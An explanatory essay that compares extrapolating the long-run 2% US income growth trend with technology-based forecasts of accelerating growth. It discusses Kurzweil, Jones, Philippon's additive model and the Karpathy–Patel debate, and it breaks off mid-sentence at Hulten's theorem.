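# Extrapolating the long-run growth trend versus forecasting from transformative technology

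## What is the argument for extrapolating the trend?

Forecasters have two main ways to predict how rich a country will be in several decades. A trend forecast continues the past path of income per person without asking which inventions will come. A technology forecast predicts inventions and estimates their effect on growth. For the United States, the two methods have long given very different answers. Income per person there has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), and those years include electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Forecasters who reason from technology have nonetheless expected growth to leave that path. The most prominent is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of speech and text recognition systems who has written about the future of computing since the 1980s.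 The disagreement matters in practice because governments have to pick a growth rate when they plan pensions and public debt.

### Growth rates and compounding

GDP per person is the value of everything a country produces in a year, corrected for inflation and divided by the population. Its growth rate is the yearly percentage change. When the population is growing, total GDP grows faster than GDP per person by roughly the population growth rate, so growth rates for the two are not directly comparable.

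If income per person y grows at a constant rate g, then after t years

y(t) = y(0) × (1 + g)^t

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y(t) = log y(0) + t × log(1 + g).

The second equation describes a straight line in t, so economists usually plot long-run income on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Steady percentage growth looks straight on such a chart, a steeper line means faster growth, and a lasting bend is a growth break.

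At 2% a year, income doubles in 35 years and multiplies by about 19.5 in 150. Over the same 150 years, 1% growth would multiply income by only 4.4, and 3% growth by 84. Explosive growth means growth about ten times as fast as is usual in today's richest economies, or roughly 20 to 30% a year, though some definitions require more than 30%. Income would double in just under four years at 20%, and in a little over two and a half at 30%.

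Constant-rate growth is easy to confuse with two other paths. On a constant-increment path, income rises by the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage rate slowly falls. On an accelerating path, the percentage rate itself goes up. Here are all three, from a starting income of 100:

| Path | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
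| Constant increment: 2 units a year | 120 | 140 | 180 | Flattens |
| Constant rate: 2% a year | 122 | 149 | 221 | Straight |
| Rate doubles each decade: 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% | 122 | 180 | 1,719 | Bends upward |

After ten years the paths are almost indistinguishable (the last two match by construction). After forty years, the accelerating economy has grown about as much as the 2% economy would in 144.

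### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The accelerating path is the one that Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expects. His law starts from a feedback. People use the products of one stage of technology to build the next stage, so each stage comes sooner than the last, and the more useful a technology becomes, the more money flows into improving it. He puts the overall rate of technical progress at a doubling every decade. On that reckoning the twenty-first century will contain on the order of 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. (A plain doubling every ten years gives nearly 15,000, so the order of magnitude does follow from the assumption.)

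Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. But he claims that a new approach takes over when the old one flattens. By his count, shrinking the transistors on a chip was the fifth such approach in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and the computing power a dollar buys kept rising across all five.

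He also gives a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows in proportion to the computing power in use, so

dW/dt = kW,

which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well, at a rate n. The equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(nt)·W, and its solution is

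W(t) = W(0) × exp[(k/n)(e^(nt) − 1)].

Here the percentage growth rate is itself growing exponentially, which Kurzweil calls "double" exponential growth. (The final formula in his essay has t squared in the exponent, which is a slower curve, but his assumptions do yield the double exponential he claims.)

The model is about computers, but Kurzweil went a step further in the same essay and predicted that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) again lists the size of the economy among the things whose growth is speeding up. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he states the law more narrowly, saying that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when the 2005 book came out. He also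 still expects the Singularity around 2045, by which he means the point when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence to a degree that is hard to comprehend today.

Kurzweil argues that most people miss this because they hold an "intuitive linear" view of history instead of a "historical exponential" one. They assume the pace of change they have recently experienced will continue. He says this mistake is natural because any short piece of an exponential curve looks straight.

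### Two meanings of "linear"

Most economists already think exponentially by Kurzweil's own definition, although he accuses them of thinking linearly. His 2005 book describes linear growth as repeatedly adding a constant and exponential growth as repeatedly multiplying by a constant. A forecast of 2% growth a year is exponential because it means multiplying by 1.02 every year.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil dismissed the projections behind the US Social Security debate as "entirely linear", though by his account they assumed 3.5% annual growth in total GDP for fifty years. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, so when he calls an economic forecast "linear", he means that it holds the growth rate constant, and his claim is that the rate will rise. Saying that technology is exponential therefore doesn't rebut a 2% growth forecast, which is also exponential, but an economist who points this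 out still hasn't answered Kurzweil's claim about the rate.

Even people who follow the subject closely can confuse a trend in the level of output with a trend in its growth rate. Under a post on Econlib (2005), an economics site, one reader asked whether projecting the 1.6% productivity growth of 1960–1992 forward for thirty years would be a linear or an exponential forecast. (The level would grow exponentially and the rate would stay constant.) A year earlier, the economist Arnold Kling, who expected growth to reach 10% a year by mid-century, asked on Econlib (2004) how far wrong a forecaster in 1900 would have been about the twentieth century. Another reader, Mark Bahner, took estimates of world GDP per person, $300 in 1850 and $679 in 1900, and extended a "linear" trend to 2000. Kling objected that a linear trend would have come out too low. He meant a trend that rises by equal dollar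 amounts, while Bahner had drawn his straight line through the growth rates, which had been rising since 1800.

Assuming growth by equal dollar amounts gives a forecast of about $1,440 for the year 2000, a constant growth rate gives about $3,480, and Bahner's line through rising growth rates gives $7,500. The estimated actual figure is $6,539, so the accelerating forecast came closest. One case does not settle much, though, and the figures are reconstructions that nobody had in 1900. They also cover the whole world, including poor countries that can grow quickly by adopting what rich ones already use, while the trend argument is mostly about the richest economies.

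### Three claims inside the argument

Kurzweil extrapolates the price of computing, while the trend forecaster extrapolates income per person. Both curves are smooth, and both camps explain the smoothness by a succession of inventions. The case for preferring the income curve rests on three claims, which need different evidence. One can be false even if the others are true.

**The stability claim** is that the growth rate has been roughly constant for a very long time. Jones's 150 years of American data are usually cited as evidence. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives a similar figure for the frontier, meaning whichever countries have the most advanced technology and the highest incomes. Growth there has been about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up and perhaps some recent slowing.

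Long income series can be used to check how far income has strayed from the trend line and whether it came back, whether other rich countries show the same pattern, and whether starting before 1870 would change the picture. These checks also depend on how accurately growth is measured. Kurzweil complained in 2001 that official statistics allowed for quality improvements of only 0.5% a year, when the economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils had estimated 1.5%. If he was right and the understatement was a constant one percentage point, true growth was faster than the published figure every year, but any acceleration would still appear in the published figures. The error could hide an acceleration only if it grew over time.

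**The double-counting claim** is that if a steady arrival of general-purpose technologies produced 2% growth, a forecaster who adds something to the 2% for the next one has counted it twice. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, engines and computers, are inventions that spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. The economics blog Conversable Economist, discussing the journal version of Jones's essay, suggests that the extraordinary run of innovations since 1870 may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2%.

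Suppose, for illustration, that 1.5 points of the 2% growth trend came from new technologies, each fading as its successor arrived. Adding one point for AI to forecast 3% growth assumes that AI comes on top of the usual supply of inventions. If AI is simply the next of those inventions, the 1.5 points already include its contribution. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes this objection to Kurzweil and credits it to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who expects human-level AI to blend into the existing 2% trend.

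A straight line on a chart cannot establish this claim, because other causes could have produced the same line. For example, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) points out that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years while income growth has stayed constant. Better evidence would be estimates of how much each big invention contributed to growth and when, along with some idea of what growth would have been without it, which is the hardest part to work out.

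**The track-record claim** is that trend forecasts have been more accurate than technology forecasts. Testing it requires forecasts written down in advance, with a number and a date, and both kinds must be scored by the same rule. There will never be many independent trials, because a fifty-year forecast takes fifty years to check.

FAI splits a technology forecast into a prediction about how fast the technology will improve and an assumption about how that improvement turns into productivity. It thinks the assumption is shakier. Barkley Rosser suggested a possible reason in the 2005 discussion on Econlib. If research has diminishing returns, the number of innovations can double without productivity growth doubling. A forecaster might therefore be right about computers and wrong about income for decades, so a good record on computers is little reason to trust their income forecasts.

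### The reply: a technology that differs in kind

The main reply is that past inventions may have kept growth steady, but they all left people doing the work that machines could not do, including most of the work of inventing. The trend has never included a machine able to replace both human labour and human researchers, so adding the effect of such a machine to the trend would not count anything twice.

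Benjamin Jones, in *AI in Research & Development* (unrelated to Charles Jones's essay), separates two effects of AI. It can improve ordinary production, such as making shoes or cars, or it can change the pace of discovery. If an invention improves production enough to raise output per person by 20% over ten years, it adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth during that decade, and then growth returns to its earlier rate. An invention that speeds up research could raise the growth rate for as long as the extra discoveries continue.

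The argument rests on a feedback loop. An economy can use its output to build more machines, though not to make more people. If machines do the research, more output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas, which raise output again. The percentage growth rate can then rise as the economy gets larger, a pattern economists call hyperbolic growth. The Coefficient Giving report adds that growth rates have risen enormously over the past 10,000 years, even though they were steady over the last century. It defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year and concludes that this is plausible this century if AI becomes advanced enough, though it also rates stagnation as highly plausible.

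Charles Jones's work offers support for both sides. He supplies the 150-year trend line, but he also calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. His main reservation is weak links, the necessary tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output. A desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but the owner is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. Jones also observes, in a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, that many past inventions automated parts of research itself, and growth stayed at 2% anyway. This somewhat weakens the argument that AI "differs in kind" from earlier technologies. That argument seems to require machines that take over nearly all the tasks in research and production, whereas earlier ones took over some. Jones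 likewise says that the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated before growth speeds up. In slides for a talk in May 2026, he still set out two scenarios, one where AI accelerates growth and one where it is "business as usual".

Evidence on this reply could come from past breaks in growth, if there were any, and their causes. It could also come from how much research machines complete without help, and whether the tasks left to people then slow everything else down. It will take longer to tell from the growth figures. In 2005, Kling asked his Econlib readers how anyone would know that the economy was on Kurzweil's path until it was almost there. On the accelerating path in the table above, growth in the second decade is 4% a year, which a strong recovery from a recession can also produce for a while.

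## How steady has growth been over the last 200 years?

The best evidence for the stability claim is a chart of American income per person that Charles Jones has published in several versions. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, plot it from 1870 to 2012 on a logarithmic scale, where it stays close to a straight line rising 1.95% a year. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, adds another decade and finds a rate of 2.0%. In constant dollars, income rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to over $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold increase. Jones notes that projecting 2% growth is a simple forecast that "has worked out very well historically".

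The line hides some variation, which Fernald and Jones break down by period:

| Period | US growth in GDP per person, per year |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76% |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23% |
| of which 1950–1973 | 2.50% |
| of which 1973–1995 | 1.82% |
| 1870–2007 | 2.03% |

Growth was almost half a percentage point faster after 1929 than before. Some of the difference comes from changes in measurement, because the later figures use better price indexes and count some intellectual investments as output. Fernald and Jones don't estimate how much of the difference this explains.

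The recovery from the 1930s is more striking than the average growth rate. Income per person fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. War production then lifted it far above the long-run trend, and it dropped again when the war ended. By the 1950s the economy was back near its old path. It could easily have resumed 2% growth from the lower level and stayed permanently below that path, so its return suggests that the trend is more than a coincidence.

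The shortfall since 2007 has not closed in the same way. Between 2007 and 2022, US income per person grew by a little over 1% a year, which left it about a tenth below the level it would have reached with 2% growth. The line on Jones's chart still looks straight, partly because of the chart's scale. Each gridline marks a doubling of income, so a shortfall of a tenth covers less than a sixth of the space between two gridlines.

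The slowdown is easier to see in total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technology's contribution to growth. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital. According to Jones, it grew by 1.1% a year in American private business from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6% a year after that. The slowdown was worse in manufacturing, the sector that statisticians measure best, where TFP growth fell from 1.6% to 0.4%. This is evidence against the suspicion of some economists that growth appears to have slowed because the statistics miss the value of free online services.

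### Starting in 1800

Growth looks less steady when the series starts seventy years earlier. In the 2004 discussion on Econlib, Mark Bahner cited estimates of American income per person of $1,420 for 1800, $4,310 for 1900 and $34,758 for 2000. By those estimates, income per person grew 1.1% a year in the nineteenth century and 2.1% in the twentieth, an average of 1.6% over the 200 years.

The difference between 1.6% and 2% is large over two centuries. American income rose about 24-fold between 1800 and 2000, while growth of 2% a year would have multiplied it by 52. Put the other way round, someone who started from income in 2000 and ran the 2% trend backwards would arrive at about $660 for 1800, less than half the estimate. So "200 years at 2%" overstates the record. The trend forecaster can claim about 150 years, after a period in which growth was slower. (If growth from 1870 to 1900 was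 already near 1.8%, growth from 1800 to 1870 must have been around 0.8%, though this mixes two datasets.)

Another reader in the same discussion looked at total GDP and got the opposite impression, that growth had slowed. Total GDP grew by 3.97% a year in the nineteenth century and 3.34% in the twentieth. But the population grew much faster in the nineteenth century, by nearly 3% a year, which accounts for most of that century's GDP growth.

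Britain led the world economy for much of the nineteenth century, but it grew more slowly than the United States has in modern times. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) fits lines to British figures from the Maddison Project, an academic collection of historical income estimates. These lines imply that income per person grew by roughly 1% a year between 1830 and 1914. The leading economy's growth rate therefore seems to have doubled at some point between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and then held fairly steady. Judging whether this was a growth break, and what caused it, depends partly on the slower growth of the centuries before 1800.

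### Leaders and followers

The American record may also make growth look more predictable than it is, because the United States stayed in front. Fernald and Jones point out that Britain was substantially richer than the United States early in the twentieth century but poorer by 1929. A British forecaster could have predicted the frontier's growth rate correctly and still misjudged how Britain's income would compare with it.

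Japan is a more recent reason for caution about extrapolating a trend. Its income per person peaked at 86% of the American level in 1995 and had fallen to 75% by the time Fernald and Jones wrote. Standard growth theory implies that an economy returns to its old path after a financial crisis, as the United States did after the Depression. Japan did not, and Fernald and Jones find this hard to explain.

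Before 1990 Japan had grown much faster than the United States, as had most of Western Europe after the war. Countries that are catching up can grow at rates the leader never reached, and they normally slow down as the gap closes. A world average mixes this catch-up with growth at the frontier. Bahner's figures for the whole world, which come from the economist Brad DeLong, show growth in income per person rising in every half-century:

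| Period | World growth in GDP per person, per year |
|---|---|
| 1750–1800 | 0.18% |
| 1800–1850 | 0.87% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.65% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.76% |
| 1950–2000 | 2.83% |

World growth could keep rising for some time even if growth in the frontier economies stayed at 2%, because more countries had begun to catch up. World growth data are therefore a poor guide to whether new technology speeds up growth, although people often cite them for that purpose.

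### What statistical tests can show

A simple way to test a trend is to fit it to early data and check how well it predicts later data. Charles Jones did this in a 1995 paper on whether changes in policy and research effort had permanently altered growth rates. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of American income from 1880 to 1929, extended it to 1987, and came within about 5% of the actual figure, despite the Depression, a world war and a huge expansion of government in between.

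Growth looks less steady in the later figures in the first table above. A forecaster who extrapolated the 1.76% growth of 1870–1929 from 1929 onwards would have expected income to multiply by 3.9 by 2007. It multiplied by 5.6, so the forecast would have been about 30% too low. The size of the error depends on the start and target years, and changes in measurement probably explain some of it. Even so, a difference of half a percentage point in the growth rate is hard to see on the chart but adds up to a serious error over 78 years.

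Economists have also tested whether income tends to return to its trend line. Suppose that the logarithm of income follows

log y(t) = a + g·t + u(t),

where u(t) is a temporary deviation that fades. After a bad decade, the economy grows faster than g until it is back on the line. The alternative is

log y(t) = log y(t−1) + g + e(t),

where e(t) is this year's shock. Here nothing pulls the economy back, so every shock shifts the level of income for good. Economists say that such a series has a "unit root". The average growth rate is g in both cases, but the forecasts differ in how uncertain they are. If a typical annual shock is 3%, then under the unit root the typical error grows with the square root of time and reaches about 21% after fifty years (3% × √50). If deviations fade, the error stops growing.

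In the 1980s, most economists thought that American output had a unit root, meaning that every shock had a permanent effect. Pierre Perron argued in 1989 that the standard test was misleading, because one large break in a trend can make a series look as if it has a unit root. When he allowed for a single drop in 1929, most of the long American series seemed to return to trend. Critics replied that he had picked the date after looking at the data, which makes it too easy to reject a unit root.

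Dan Ben-David and David Papell addressed this objection in 1995 by estimating the date from the data. They used more than a century of income figures for a group of mostly rich countries. The typical country grew steadily for several decades, suffered a sudden drop in output (usually in a war or the Depression), and then grew about twice as fast as before. The faster growth often continued long after the country had passed its old growth path, so it was more than a recovery. Their results make the straight American line look like an exception among rich countries, although many of the others had room to catch up with the leading economies.

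None of these tests can prove that growth will stay at 2%. A test for a return to trend examines whether output comes back to the trend line after deviating from it, and assumes that the line has a constant slope, apart from any breaks the researcher allows. Steady growth can also come from causes that will run out. Fernald and Jones attribute more than three-quarters of American growth since 1950 to rising education and research effort, which cannot keep rising forever, and they conclude that 150 years of roughly constant growth do not mean the country is on a "steady-state path".

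### Three straight lines

Anyone who extends a trend has to decide which quantity should follow a straight line. On a constant-increment path it is income itself, and on a constant-rate path it is the logarithm of income. A forecaster can also draw the line through the growth rate,

g(t) = g(0) + k·t,

so that the percentage itself rises by k each year. The logarithm of income is then approximately log y(0) + g(0)·t + k·t²/2, which bends upward, though less steeply in the long run than Kurzweil's double exponential.

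Here is what the three lines imply for an economy with an income of 100 in 2025:

| What stays straight | Income in 2035 | Income in 2100 | Growth rate in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: 2 units added each year | 120 | 250 | 0.8% |
| Logarithm of income: 2% a year | 122 | 442 | 2% |
| Growth rate: rises steadily from 2% to 4% | 124 | about 920 | 4% |

The forecasts for 2100 differ by a factor of almost four, yet one ordinary recession could hide the difference between them in 2035.

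Bahner's forecast of world income in 2000 was only about 15% too high, a rare case where extending the growth rate in a straight line worked well. On Econlib, he extended the rates up to 1900 (0.18%, 0.87% and 1.65%) and projected a rate of 3.2% for 2000. Averaging the rates at the start and end of the century gave 2.43% a year, close to the 2.29% that DeLong's figures show.

The match is less impressive on a closer look. Bahner averaged growth over fifty-year periods and placed each average at the end of its period. If he had placed each one in the middle, the same method would have given average growth of about 2.7% and an income of roughly $10,000 in 2000, which is 55% too high. His forecasts also change greatly as new data are added. Extending the line from 1900 to 2100 gave an income of $678,000. When he added the actual rates for the two halves of the twentieth century, the forecast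 fell to $168,000.

Extrapolation does worse on American data. Growth rose from 1.1% in the nineteenth century to 2.1% in the twentieth, and extending that increase in a straight line gives about 3% for the twenty-first. Instead, growth fell during the century's first two decades.

### Philippon's additive growth

Philippon, an economist at New York University, claims that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a constant amount, rather than by a constant percentage as textbook models assume. If he is right, the percentage growth of TFP, on which the 2% trend depends, has been falling for decades.

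His starting point is a standard formula for output,

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is hours worked, and α is about 0.3. A is TFP, which economists calculate as whatever output the other two terms leave unexplained. The exponential model expects TFP to be A(t)·(1+g)^τ after τ years. The additive model expects A(t) + b·τ.

To compare the additive and exponential models of total factor productivity (TFP), Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983, one committed to each model, with American data going back to 1947. Both models fit those 37 years about equally well. Over the years to 2019, the additive forecast stays close to the actual path, while the exponential one ends up far too high. In the additive model, if TFP is 1 in 1947, it rises by about 0.0245 a year, which is 2.45% growth at the start, about half that after forty years and 1% after sixty. On Philippon's account,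 the slowdown in productivity growth after its post-war peak, which economists have spent a lot of effort on, needs no explanation because they were comparing growth with the wrong benchmark.

He then repeats the comparison on data from 1890 to 2019, with forecasters who update their estimate of the trend every year. The table gives the typical size of the errors, as a fraction of average TFP over the period:

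| Forecasts | Additive model | Exponential model |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 10 years ahead | 0.086 | 0.107 |
| United States, 20 years ahead | 0.145 | 0.209 |
| 23 countries, 10 years ahead | 0.130 | 0.171 |
| 23 countries, 10 years ahead, 1950–2019 only | 0.102 | 0.162 |

The additive model did better in all 23 countries. It also did better for Taiwan and Thailand, which economists usually describe as growth miracles. Philippon thinks the exponential model fails because it compounds a run of good years.

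The additive benchmark also changes how countries compare. In units of American TFP in 1947, the United States added 0.023 a year up to 1990 and 0.027 a year afterwards, so by this measure its growth did not slow. Japan's annual gain fell from 0.029 to 0.012, and the euro area's from 0.037 to 0.016. Philippon considers these drops too large to be explained by the end of catch-up.

If productivity grows by equal amounts each year, income per person should still curve upward, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to install more capital. In the long run, income is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), where A is productivity, and with α at 0.3 the exponent is about 1.4. Each year's gain in income is larger than the last, while the percentage growth rate drifts towards zero. This is how Philippon reconciles his model with the chart of American income. He fitted an exponential and a quadratic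 curve to 130 years of this income data, and the quadratic fitted slightly better. The exponential missed income at the end of the period by about $8,000, or 13%, which is hard to notice on a logarithmic scale. He favours neither curve, because a good fit to past data is weak evidence of how well a curve will forecast.

If population stays constant, the additive model implies that American GDP will multiply by 1.59 from 2020 to 2060, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76. The exponential model implies that it will double, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6. In the example above, an income of 100 in 2025 would reach only about 210 in 2100 using Philippon's inputs, compared with 250 from adding 2 units a year. The difference arises because growth in his model has already fallen to about 1.3% by 2025.

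The model has to allow for breaks in the trend. With its 1890 level set to 1, American total factor productivity grew by 0.017 a year before the 1930s and by 0.057 a year afterwards. A statistical test dates the change to 1933, though Philippon places it anywhere between the late 1920s and the start of the Second World War. He links the change to the spread of electric power and the combustion engine. For Britain, where he has to infer productivity from income, he finds breaks around 1650 and 1830.

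To allow for these, he proposes a mixed model where growth is usually additive, but each year there is a 0.5 to 1% chance that a new general-purpose technology resets the annual gain. The new gain is proportional to the level of TFP at the time, so a country that has become richer can expect a bigger jump. Over several centuries, this process could look roughly exponential.

Philippon defends the additive model with a thought experiment about electricity, in which the productivity boom of the 1930s comes twenty years earlier. In the exponential model, each gain also enlarges every later gain, so American output per hour today would be twice as high, which he finds implausible. In the additive model, GDP would be about 15% higher. He argues that new ideas "add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it". Exponential growth would require discoveries to keep improving the tools of discovery,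 and he finds it hard to think of examples outside computer manufacturing. He considers it almost impossible in services "short of a true AI revolution".

### The replies to Philippon

The clearest limitation of Philippon's result is that it concerns TFP, while the trend argument concerns income. Marginal Revolution's *Additive Growth* (2022), a blog post with the same title as the paper, notes that GDP in advanced economies did look exponential until recently. Philippon attributes this partly to rising education, which boosted growth in the twentieth century and may not do so again. The post also questions whether TFP means much. TFP is a residual, so if more innovation now comes built into new equipment, statisticians may count it as investment and record lower TFP.

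Other critics focused on the breaks. *Is growth linear not exponential*, a reply on the Roots of Progress blog, calls the twentieth-century evidence compelling but the long-run model incomplete. Growth over many centuries has been faster than linear, so the breaks should become larger or more frequent over time, and a fixed yearly chance of a break does not explain why they would. A commenter on the post adds that a line with one break has four adjustable numbers, while a plain exponential curve has two. He simulated 133 years of exponential growth with random shocks, and the broken line consistently fitted the data better even though it was the wrong model. He also gave little weight to the evidence from fast-growing Asian economies, since growth in countries that are catching up should slow anyway.

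*Report likelihood ratios*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, tries to measure how strong the evidence is. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed data are under two models. On American TFP since 1954, the ratio is about 50 to 1 in favour of the additive model. But annual growth rates also became less volatile over that time, and the additive model predicts this without any extra assumption, because shocks of constant size become smaller in percentage terms as TFP rises. When both models allow for falling volatility, the ratio drops to 1.56, which would move someone from even odds to a 61% probability for the additive model. On the long British series, with the same break dates for both models, the ratio is 3,742 to 1 in favour of the exponential model. The post warns against taking that number literally, because an error in the fitting is more likely than such extreme odds.

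Philippon has since returned to the question with Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board and López-Salido. Their paper, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon 2026), supplies the kind of calculation the LessWrong post asked for. They let the trend in each model drift over time, forecast American TFP ten years ahead from every year since 1890, and score each model by the probability it gave to what happened. They give the additive model a starting weight of 10%. The weight stays near 10% until the 1970s, then climbs almost to 100%, with a brief dip in the 2000s. It also ends near 100% when both models allow for breaks in the trend or for changing volatility. The typical error in the ten-year forecasts is 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential one, with TFP in 1890 set at 1.

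These results answer much of the criticism about volatility and unequal numbers of parameters, but they still seem less decisive than a weight near 100% suggests. Ten-year forecasts made in consecutive years share nine years of outcomes, so more than a century of forecasts covers only about a dozen separate decades. Callum Jones and colleagues do scale down the effect of each new score, partly because neither model is likely to be exactly true. They concede that they could not reject models that curve upward more gently than an exponential. A commenter on the LessWrong post had similarly objected that there are plenty of curves between an exponential and a straight line.

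Their evidence from other countries is similar, with some exceptions. The additive model wins clearly in Taiwan and Korea, while China is ambiguous because its productivity took off around 1980 and sped up again after 2000. (The paper names Ireland as the one country among the 23 where the additive model forecasts worse, but in its own table of forecast errors that country is Greece.)

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has included ten-year productivity forecasts since 1992, and they fit the additive model much better than the exponential one. Where the survey forecasts differ from the additive model's, the model's were usually closer to the outcome, especially between 2010 and 2020. Forecasters don't need to believe in additive growth to produce such numbers, because someone who assumes constant percentage growth but lowers the percentage after each disappointing decade will make much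 the same forecasts.

Neither model helps predict breaks in growth. Callum Jones and colleagues find that both models' forecasts for the 1950s were much too low, because nothing in the earlier data pointed to the jump of the 1930s. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper, they use more careful wording and call American productivity growth "conditionally additive". Breaks also take time to recognise. Philippon estimates that someone watching British productivity in 1830, with all the data he uses, would not have noticed the change until about 1850.

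## Are past and predicted inventions already in the trend?

A forecaster who extends the 2% trend assumes that inventions will keep coming, without assuming any particular one. Adding a predicted invention on top of the trend can therefore count it twice.

Some arithmetic makes the double-counting claim more precise. Suppose a major invention arrives every T years, and each one eventually adds a to the logarithm of income per person. Inventions then contribute an average of a/T to annual growth. An invention that raises income per person by 35% adds 0.30 to the logarithm, so one every twenty years contributes 1.5 percentage points a year. Education, investment and everything else supply the remaining half point of a 2% trend.

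The forecast should rise above 2% only if AI has a larger effect on income than the earlier inventions in this series or comes sooner. An invention that raised income by 82%, twice the average effect on the logarithmic scale, would lift growth to 3.5% for its twenty years. An average invention that came ten years early would bring some growth forward, but the long-run rate would rise only if later inventions also came at shorter intervals.

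A trend forecast can be too high if an invention disappoints. In the example, growth would drop to 0.5% until another source of growth appeared. In slides from February 2026, Jones suggests that AI may be just the latest great idea that lets the economy continue at 2% "for a while longer", a view he calls pessimistic but possible.

### The inventions behind the 2%

Jones points to the inventions, from electricity to the internet, that fall within the 150 years he examines. Electricity alone transformed factories and city life in the fifty years after Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s. Yet "apparently none of these innovations" changed America's long-run growth rate, Jones writes in a passage that Conversable Economist quotes. Conversable Economist asks what a forecaster in 1970 would have predicted after learning how much cheaper computing power would become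 over the next half-century, and continued growth of 2% would not have been the obvious answer.

Electricity is the hardest case for Jones, because Philippon links the productivity jump of the 1930s to electric power and the combustion engine. The economist Chad Syverson also writes, in a 2026 paper for the think tank EIG, that past general-purpose technologies "spurred productivity accelerations".

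Both views can be right if an invention speeds up growth for a few decades and then fades. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the innovation-policy think tank ITIF, describes long waves of this kind. Once a general-purpose technology is cheap and good enough, the economy typically grows strongly for 20 to 30 years, then slows when nearly everyone has the technology and improvements become smaller. American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year afterwards, and ITIF tentatively attributes this slowdown to the end of such a wave. But there have been only a few waves, and it is easy to fit one to a slowdown after the fact.

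If the wave theory is correct, the risk of double counting depends on the starting rate. The 150-year average already includes both strong and weak decades, so adding an ordinary new wave to it would be double counting. The rate since 2007, 1.6%, comes from a period that ITIF regards as the gap between waves, so a forecaster who adds something to it for AI isn't necessarily counting anything twice, at least for the next 20 or 30 years.

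In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) separate innovations whose effect on growth ends when the market is saturated from two kinds with long-lasting effects: general-purpose technologies and "inventions in the method of invention", which change how people do research. If AI is either kind, it could keep contributing to growth after it has finished spreading. But electricity and computers were general-purpose technologies too, so the historical record already includes technologies of that kind.

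### Karpathy and Patel

FAI used Andrej Karpathy's version of the double-counting argument against Kurzweil. Karpathy explained the argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had looked for AI in GDP, expecting growth to go up. He then looked for computers and mobile phones, which he considered transformative, and concluded that "you can't find them in GDP" either. He pointed out that the early iPhone lacked an App Store and many other features that people now associate with it. In his view, new technologies improve and spread so slowly that their effects average out into the same exponential curve.

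He applies this to research as well. Compilers, search engines and code editors all helped engineers to build the next generation of software, and language models now do the same. Karpathy therefore thinks that an intelligence explosion has been going on for decades and that AI systems helping to build better AI systems is "business as usual". When Patel asked whether he meant that growth would continue to speed up, as it has over the last 10,000 years, Karpathy first said yes. He then clarified that he expected the rate to stay where it is, which is the only answer that fits his argument. (The episode's description mentions about 2.5 centuries of 2% growth, a century more than the American record supports.)

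Patel objected that a machine able to replace a person differs from earlier technologies "because it's labor itself". He said that founders complain most about a shortage of talented people, and that human-level AI would be like adding billions of them. These AIs would also find their own place in the economy, as a skilled immigrant does, by starting companies and inventing products. Karpathy answered that computers were labour too. They took over information processing that people used to do, and self-driving cars are now taking over another kind of work, without any visible effect on the trend.

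Patel also brought up the Industrial Revolution, when growth went from about 0.2% to 2% a year. Karpathy was suspicious of records from before that time, and thought Patel was assuming a sudden jump with no historical precedent. But Patel's argument didn't depend on a sudden jump. He said that someone living in 1770 or 1870 would not have noticed one crucial invention, yet growth still became ten times faster.

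This is a good reply to the part of Karpathy's argument about slow adoption. Slow adoption spreads an invention's effect over more years but doesn't reduce the total. If AI took fifty years to spread but left people ten times richer than they would have been without it, it would still add more than 4.5 percentage points a year to growth. For growth to stay at 2%, AI's total effect would also have to be about as large as that of earlier inventions, and slow adoption alone gives no reason to expect that.

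Patel's other example is weaker. He mentioned that places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen started with many capable people and little capital, and had decades of growth above 10%. But they could also copy technology and business methods from richer economies. The leading economies have nobody to copy from, so AI would have to supply new methods as well as workers.

### How much one sector can add

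Growth accounting gives a way to look for computers in GDP without relying on the shape of a chart. Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, says how much a productivity gain in one sector adds to productivity in the whole economy. In its simplest form,

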